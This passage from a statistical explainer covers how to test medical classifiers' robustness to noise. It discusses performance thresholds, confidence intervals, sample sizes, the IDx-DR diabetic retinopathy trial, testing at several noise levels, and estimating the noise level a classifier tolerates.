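The developer must set the threshold before the assessment and justify it in the documentation. If the measured value is below the threshold, the system counts as robust. The draft does not prescribe a confidence interval for this comparison, so a system can pass because of a lucky measurement. With a threshold of 6.5 points, the hospital's classifier would pass. But if its true loss is 6 points, another tester doing five new runs would measure a loss above 6.5 points about 36% of the time.

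A developer can follow the draft and still use the stricter rule by requiring the upper limit of the interval for the loss to be below the threshold. The draft also lets developers set the threshold during development, taking a baseline evaluation into account. This could tempt them to choose a threshold they already expect the system to meet.

A non-inferiority test checks whether a loss stays within a limit. *DxGoals* gives an example of two hypothetical HPV tests, in which test B must keep at least 95% of the benefit of test A. For ruling out disease, B keeps an estimated 102.1% of the benefit, with an interval from 95.1% to 109.7%, so it narrowly passes. For detecting disease, it keeps only 64.3%, with an interval from 57.8% to 71.5%, so it fails. A tester could make the same comparison for one classifier, using its results on clean data as test A and its results on noisy data as test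 B.

### The random forest and the 80% goal

In the 2022 study, the random forest's accuracy under Gaussian noise at *s* = 1 averaged 84.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.17 points over 1,000 repetitions. This gives a Monte Carlo interval of about 84.4% to 85.0%. (This interval and the limits below are new calculations from the published figures.) The forest easily passes the 80% goal, but it would fail a 5-point limit on accuracy loss because it loses 7.0 points.

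Single runs give less assurance that the classifier meets the goal. The 80% goal is only 0.91 standard deviations below the mean, so if the accuracies follow a bell curve, about 18% of runs fall below it. Each run in this study trained a new forest. A developer with data this noisy would probably train only one, and would have nearly a one in five chance of getting a forest that scored below 80% on these 48 children.

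If the hospital cares about single runs, it can set a goal for them, such as "at least 95% of runs must reach 80%". The random forest would miss this goal because its one-sided tolerance limit is about 76%. Partial least squares-discriminant analysis would pass because its limit is about 83%.

The published summary doesn't show whether the forest would reach 80% on new children, because the interval's half-width for them could be anywhere from 1.1 to 10.1 points.

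| Claim about the random forest at *s* = 1 | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on these 48 children is at least 80% | 84.4% | Met |
| At least 95% of runs on these children reach 80% | About 76% | Missed |
| Average accuracy on new children is at least 80% | Between 74.6% and 83.6% | Unknown |

A report that says only "the classifier passed at 80%" leaves the reader to guess which of these claims it means.

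### The number of test cases

To test a goal for future patients, the hospital needs enough test cases. Suppose each case gets one draw of noise, the goal is *g*, and the classifier's true accuracy under noise is *a*. The approximate number of cases is

*n* = [ (1.96 √(*g*(1 − *g*)) + 0.84 √(*a*(1 − *a*))) / (*a* − *g*) ]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false pass to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives a good classifier an 80% chance of passing. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises that chance to 90%. With a goal of 80% and a true accuracy of 85%, the numerator is 0.784 + 0.300 = 1.084. Dividing it by the 0.05 gap between the two accuracies and squaring the result gives about 470 cases.

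| True accuracy | Cases for an 80% chance of passing | Cases for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 3,070 | 4,070 |
| 85% | 470 | 620 |
| 90% | 110 | 140 |

The number of test cases needed rises steeply as the true accuracy approaches the goal, because halving the gap between them roughly quadruples it. A developer who expects to pass narrowly should therefore plan for a very large test set.

The 48 test children in the 2022 study are far too few to tell an accuracy of 85% from one of 80%. By an exact binomial calculation, a classifier would have to label at least 44 of them correctly (91.7%) in a single noisy run to show that its accuracy is above 80%. If its true accuracy were 85%, it would reach 44 only 13% of the time.

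If success rates varied between patients as much as in the hospital's example, even unlimited noise draws for each case would only reduce the 470 cases to about 275.

### The 2018 trial of an eye test

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on real patients, without simulated noise. This classifier examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and analysed complete results for 819, of whom 198 had more than mild disease.

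The trial had two sets of figures that a reader could take for the goal:

| Measure | Value to rule out | Value the trial was designed for | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The sensitivity estimate exceeds the goal of 85%, as the abstract reports, but its interval includes 85%. The statistical test used 75%, and the whole interval is well above that. The trial therefore shows that sensitivity is above 75% but does not establish that it is above 85%. The specificity interval is entirely above both figures.

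The researchers also based the sample size on the lower figure. They needed 149 patients with the disease to have at least an 85% chance of distinguishing a sensitivity of 85% from one of 75%, and the formula above gives the same number. They would have needed about 2,000 such patients to show that sensitivity is above 85% if its true value is 87.2%.

In a worst-case analysis, the researchers assumed that the classifier was wrong about all 40 participants who had no complete reference diagnosis. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. The whole interval is still above 75% but is now below 85%, so whether the classifier passes depends on the goal.

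Another 33 participants got no result from the classifier because their photographs were too poor. In a noise test, a quality check can raise a classifier's score by rejecting the hardest cases. Suppose the check rejects 10 of the hospital's 50 noisy samples and the classifier labels 34 of the other 40 correctly. The classifier's accuracy is then 85% on the accepted samples, but only 68% of all 50 samples get a correct label.

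The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the quality check rejects and repeating the analysis with all of them counted as errors. In the trial, 10 of the 33 rejected participants had the disease. If those 10 are counted as missed cases, sensitivity is 173 out of 208, or 83.2%, with an interval of about 77.5% to 87.6%. The classifier would still meet the 75% goal.

IDx-DR also shows that a limit on the loss can give a different result from an absolute goal. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, about ten points higher than in the trial. IDx-DR would therefore have failed a test that limited the loss to 5 points, even though it met its absolute goal. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trial used a stricter reference diagnosis as well as less experienced photographers.

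### Several noise levels

A noise test usually has several levels, and a classifier can falsely pass at any of them. If its true accuracy is just below the goal at ten levels, and the tester draws noise separately for each, the classifier has a 2.5% chance of passing at any given level and about a 22% chance of passing at least one. Whether the tester has to correct for this depends on what the tester wants to claim.

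If the classifier must pass at every level, no correction is necessary. A classifier that should fail overall is below the goal at one or more levels. To pass by mistake, it would have to pass at those levels too, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%. Abràmoff and colleagues used this approach for their two goals, testing sensitivity and specificity at 2.5% each and requiring both to pass.

Requiring a pass at every level makes good classifiers fail more often. If a classifier has an 80% chance of passing at each of three levels, its chance of passing all three is about 51% if the results are independent. Using the same patients and random numbers at every level usually makes the results more similar, which raises this chance.

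Often the tester would rather know which levels the classifier can handle. In that case, the tester can use a fixed order:

1. Before the test, list the levels from the weakest noise to the strongest.
2. Test the weakest level with an ordinary 95% interval.
3. If the lower limit is above the goal, go to the next level.
4. Stop at the first level where it is not, and claim only the levels before it.

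With a goal of 80%, the hospital's classifier passes at *s* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5, and the procedure stops at *s* = 1.0. With a goal of 85%, the procedure stops at *s* = 0.5 because the result there is undecided, which doesn't count as a pass.

This procedure needs no correction either, however many levels there are. The tester can make a false claim only if the classifier passes at the first level on the list where its true accuracy is below the goal, and the chance of this is at most 2.5%. If the classifier fails there, the test ends, so the tester can't make a false claim at a later level.

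The guarantee holds even if accuracy doesn't fall steadily as noise increases. A classifier trained on noisy data might be more accurate with moderate noise than with very little. The procedure could then stop too early, but this would not raise the chance of a false claim. Starting with the weakest noise makes sense because most classifiers are most likely to pass at that level.

One unlucky result at a weak noise level ends the test, and the tester can't skip that level even if the results at a stronger one look good. A few levels that matter in practice are therefore better than a long list of closely spaced ones. The procedure covers only the levels on the list, so estimating the exact noise level at which accuracy drops below the goal requires a different calculation.

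The same reasoning applies to groups of patients and types of noise. FDA recommends examining performance in subgroups, such as those defined by age and sex, and ISO's draft requires developers to test both single perturbations and meaningful combinations of them. If every subgroup must pass, no correction for multiple testing is necessary, but each subgroup needs enough cases of its own. To tell 85% from 80% in each of four age groups, the hospital would need about 470 patients per group, or 1,880 in total.

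## How much noise can a classifier take before it misses the goal?

The tolerated noise level is the highest at which a classifier still meets its performance goal. A tester can sometimes predict it from the accuracy on clean data with simple arithmetic, but more often has to simulate several noise levels and estimate where mean accuracy falls to the goal.

### The straight-line rule

In the 2022 blood-test study, mean accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as replacement noise took over more of the data, from above 90% to about 50%. Chuah and colleagues conclude that a developer can estimate in advance how much replacement noise a classifier will tolerate. They don't print a formula, but their rule amounts to

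*A*(*p*) = *A*₀ − *p*(*A*₀ − 0.5)

where *A*₀ is the clean accuracy and *p* is the share of values replaced. Setting *A*(*p*) equal to the goal *g* and solving for *p* gives the tolerated level:

*p*\* = (*A*₀ − *g*) / (*A*₀ − 0.5)

A classifier with a clean accuracy of 93.8% and a goal of 80% can take noise in about 32% of values (0.138/0.438 = 0.315) before its mean accuracy drops below the goal. At that level the mean equals the goal, so about half of single runs fall below it.

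The estimate depends heavily on the clean accuracy, which in this case comes from 45 correct labels for 48 children. With one more correct label, *p*\* would be about 35%, and with one fewer it would be 28%. The exact 95% interval for 45 out of 48 is 82.8% to 98.7%, and putting its ends into the formula shows how uncertain *p*\* is for new children:

| Clean accuracy | *p*\* for a goal of 80% | *p*\* for a goal of 85% |
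|---|---|---|
| 82.8% (lower limit) | 9% | None (already below the goal) |
| 93.8% (estimate) | 32% | 20% |
| 98.7% (upper limit) | 38% | 28% |

These figures also assume that the line is straight, so the true uncertainty is larger.

For small classifiers, predicting the result instead of simulating it saves little time. In the same study, training and scoring a classifier on 1,000 random splits took from 2.6 minutes for partial least squares-discriminant analysis to 47 minutes for the neural network. A simulation at *p* = 0.3 would therefore be a quick way to check the rule.

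### When the line is exact

The line is exactly straight if the classifier is frozen and the noise affects a random share *p* of whole cases. Each case then has a probability *p* of being noisy and 1 − *p* of being clean, so the mean accuracy is a weighted average:

*A*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)*A*₀ + *pA*<sub>all</sub>

Here *A*<sub>all</sub> is the mean accuracy when every case is noisy. The tolerated share is (*A*₀ − *g*)/(*A*₀ − *A*<sub>all</sub>).

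Suppose the hospital buys a second instrument whose noise corresponds to *s* = 1.0. Accuracy is 92% on clean samples and 74.8% on noisy ones, so average accuracy stays at or above 80% as long as the second instrument measures no more than 12/17.2, or about 70%, of the samples. The average may be a poor guide to safety, because patients whose samples go to the second instrument get the right label only 74.8% of the time.

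Chuah and colleagues used this design in their 2024 imaging study. For the networks they trained on clean images, the mean accuracies with 0% and 100% of the test images perturbed determine the means at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so the intermediate test sets only show how much accuracy varies between test sets.

The line also implies that the average error rate with all images perturbed was below 38.8%, a limit the paper doesn't state. The average was 15.3% on clean images and below 20% when a fifth of the images were rotated, tilted or blurred. Perturbing a fifth of the images therefore added less than 4.7 points, and perturbing all of them would add five times as much, which is less than 23.5 points.

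### When noise replaces single values

In the blood-test study, the noise replaced values separately for each metabolite, so one child might have two false readings out of five and another child none. Mean accuracy then depends on which combinations of features the noise replaces. For a frozen classifier with *F* features, it is

*A*(*p*) = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> *p*<sup>|*S*|</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*F*−|*S*|</sup> *A*<sub>*S*</sub>

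The sum runs over every possible set *S* of replaced features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *A*<sub>*S*</sub> is the mean accuracy when the noise replaces exactly those features in every case. The sum is a polynomial in *p* whose degree is at most the number of features. With five metabolites there are only 32 sets, so a tester could calculate the whole curve from 32 simulated accuracies.

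The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced sums of this form in 1972 to describe games in which each player joins a coalition with some probability. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treat features as the players and use the sum to estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's performance.

With two features, the noise replaces neither with probability (1 − *p*)², only the first with probability *p*(1 − *p*), only the second with the same probability, and both with probability *p*². The next table compares three imaginary classifiers that are 94% accurate on clean data and 50% accurate when both features are replaced. For a goal of 80% accuracy, the straight-line rule gives all three a tolerated level of 31.8%.

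| How the classifier uses its two features | Accuracy with either one replaced | Mean accuracy at *p* = 31.8% | True tolerated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes separately | 72% | 80.0% | 31.8% |
| Both measure the same thing | 77% | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Only their ratio matters | 50% | 70.5% | 17.4% |

In the first row, replacing one feature lowers accuracy by 22 points and replacing both lowers it by 44, so the losses add up and the line is straight. When both features measure the same thing, the remaining one partly compensates, and the curve lies above the line. When only the ratio of the two features matters, a single false value ruins the result. In that case, a laboratory that trusted the rule would expect 80% accuracy and get 70.5%.

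For two features, the losses add up exactly if the classes are equally common, the features are independent within each class, and the false values have the same overall distribution as the real ones. These conditions aren't enough with three or more features. For example, a majority vote among three independent tests that are each right 80% of the time has a clean accuracy of 89.6%. The rule gives a tolerated noise level of 24%, but the true level is 29%.

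Retraining complicates the curve's shape further because the classifier then changes with *p*. Another data set could therefore give curved lines instead of the nearly straight ones in the 2022 study.

The rule also implies that all classifiers with the same clean accuracy tolerate the same amount of noise, which would make training for robustness pointless. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) provides evidence against this. It plots the error rate as more pixels are blanked out in images of handwritten digits. Classifiers trained to expect missing pixels were more robust than standard ones.

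### Unequal classes

When noise has replaced every value, the classifier's labels no longer depend on the patient, but this doesn't always mean 50% accuracy. If a share *π* of the cases have the disease and the classifier labels a share *r* of cases "disease", its expected accuracy is

*A*<sub>all</sub> = *πr* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *r*)

This equals 50% only if *π* or *r* is one half. The two classes in the blood-test study were almost equally common, so its endpoints were close to 50%. In the imaging study, 62.5% of the test X-rays showed pneumonia. Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of 93.8% on such a test set. If it labels everything "pneumonia" once the data are pure noise, the endpoint is 62.5% and a straight line reaches 80% at *p* = 44%. If it labels everything "healthy", the endpoint is 37.5% and the line reaches 80% at *p* = 25%.

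Chuah and colleagues write in the imaging paper that an error rate close to 0.5 indicates random predictions. But 82.6% of their ultrasound images showed a tumour, so a program that always answered "tumour" would have an error rate of 17.4% at every noise level.

### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise has no endpoint like the one at *p* = 1, because values at *s* = 1 still contain much of the original signal. Its effect also isn't proportional to *s*. In a classifier with a single feature, suppose a patient's value lies one standard deviation from the cut-off. The chance that noise pushes it across is about 3 in 10 million at *s* = 0.2, 2.3% at *s* = 0.5, 16% at *s* = 1 and 31% at *s* = 2. A straight line from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1 would predict 8% at *s* = 0.5, more than three times the true figure.

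As noise increases, the error over a whole test set often follows an S-shaped curve, with a flat start, a steep middle and a plateau where the predictions are mostly noise. Levene and Harris fitted their error bounds with one such curve, the Gompertz function. With noise in every value, their error for handwritten digits began to rise quickly at about *s* = 0.19, but the curve for their breast cancer classifier had no flat start. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) reports a similar shape for language models with noise added to their internal states. Accuracy was fairly stable at first, then fell steeply and levelled off near chance.

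In the blood-test study, all six classifiers still averaged more than 80% at *s* = 1, the highest level of Gaussian noise tested. The study therefore shows only that the tolerated level is above 1.0, based on their average on these 48 children.

### Estimating the crossing from simulations

The simplest estimate is the first simulated noise level at which accuracy falls below the goal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used this method in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* on small classifiers that detect moral content from a language model's internal activations. The threshold was 60% accuracy, and the noise levels were 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The estimate is rough because these levels are far apart. For example, a recorded value of 3 means that accuracy fell below 60% somewhere between 1 and 3.

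Reblitz-Richardson also points out that a classifier that is below the threshold on clean data automatically gets the lowest level, 0.1, and one that never falls below it gets the highest, 10. Reporting these results as "none" and "above 10" is clearer. Averages that include the capped values can be misleading, so Reblitz-Richardson extended the grid to 100 where many classifiers had reached the cap.

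Linear interpolation makes better use of the simulated means. The hospital's classifier averaged 86.0% at *s* = 0.5 and 74.8% at *s* = 1.0, so the estimated crossing for a goal of 80% is

0.5 + 0.5 × (86.0 − 80) / (86.0 − 74.8) = 0.77

This assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line between the two levels. More levels near the crossing would make that assumption less important.

A tester who has simulated many noise levels can fit a curve to the mean accuracies. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* for neural networks on analog hardware, whose calculations are inherently noisy. They fitted a falling logistic curve, giving less weight to the less certain points, and estimated the noise level at which accuracy is halfway between its maximum and minimum. Fitting a curve also gives an error estimate for this midpoint and is less sensitive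 to random fluctuations than picking the simulated level whose accuracy is closest to halfway.

The midpoint is usually not the performance goal. If accuracy falls from 94% to 50%, for example, the midpoint is at 72%. The same curve gives the crossing for any goal between the two extremes:

tolerated level = midpoint + *w* ln[(*A*<sub>max</sub> − *g*) / (*g* − *A*<sub>min</sub>)]

where *w* describes how gradually the curve falls. For a goal of 80%, the crossing is 0.76*w* below the midpoint.

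A monotone smoothing spline is more flexible because it can follow any shape that never rises. A chance rise in one simulated mean therefore can't produce several crossings. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) fitted such curves to image classifiers' results in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They drew the strength of each corruption at random from a continuous range instead of a few fixed levels, which avoids large gaps in the data. A monotone curve is a poor choice if accuracy really rises with moderate noise.

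### An interval for the tolerated level

The flatter the curve, the more an error in accuracy changes the estimate of the tolerated noise level. Near the hospital's crossing, accuracy falls by 2.24 points for each increase of 0.1 in *s*. Variation between noise draws alone gives an interval of about 0.77 ± 0.13. The choice of patients matters more. If another set of patients lowered the whole curve by 7.9 points, the half-width for new patients at *s* = 0.5, the crossing would move to 0.40. If they raised it by as much, accuracy would still be 82.7% at *s* = 1.0, and the curve would not cross the goal in the tested range. The interval therefore runs from roughly 0.4 to somewhere above 1.0.

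A bootstrap that resamples both cases and repetitions can include both sources of uncertainty:

1. Resample the cases, and use the same cases at all noise levels.
2. Resample the repetitions. If the levels share random numbers, use the same repetitions at each level.
3. Calculate the mean accuracies, fit the curve again and record where it crosses the goal.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the crossings.

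In some resamples, accuracy may never cross the goal. The tester should count these as "above the highest level" or, if even the clean accuracy misses the goal, as zero. Leaving these resamples out would make the interval too narrow.

Another option is to draw new noise for each resample. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) describes a test of this kind, which repeatedly draws batches of images and applies a newly chosen random change to each image.

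The same paper estimates how much visual change people tolerate. Participants saw altered photographs for a fifth of a second and said whether they showed a car. The researchers grouped the photographs by how much they had changed visually, and looked for the level at which performance fell significantly below that on the originals. Unlike a limit based on a fixed accuracy goal, this one depends on the sample size. A smaller drop can be significant in a larger sample, so the estimated tolerance may be lower.

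### A laboratory's own error rate

A tolerated noise level of 32% is useful only to a laboratory that can put an upper limit on its own error rate. If the laboratory is confident that fewer than 10% of its readings are false, the straight line predicts an accuracy of at least 89%.

The laboratory can estimate such a limit by measuring some samples again. Suppose it checks 100 readings, each from a different sample, and finds no false ones. The upper 95% limit on its error rate is then about 3%, well below the 9% at the lower end of the interval for *p*\*. If it finds five false readings, the limit is about 10%, which is above that 9% but far below the estimate of 32%. A repeat on the same instrument can miss a fault that affects both measurements, so some checks should use another instrument.

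A "false" reading here is one that has nothing to do with the patient, because that is what replacement noise produces. For small errors, such as a reading that is 5% too high, the laboratory should instead use the Gaussian scale and estimate its own *s* by measuring the same samples repeatedly.

The "clean" data in a study already contain some measurement error, and the simulation adds more. A laboratory with the same instruments and error rate as the study is therefore at *p* = 0, and only errors beyond the study's rate count towards the 32%. To use the tolerated level, a laboratory needs to know the study's error rate as well as its own.
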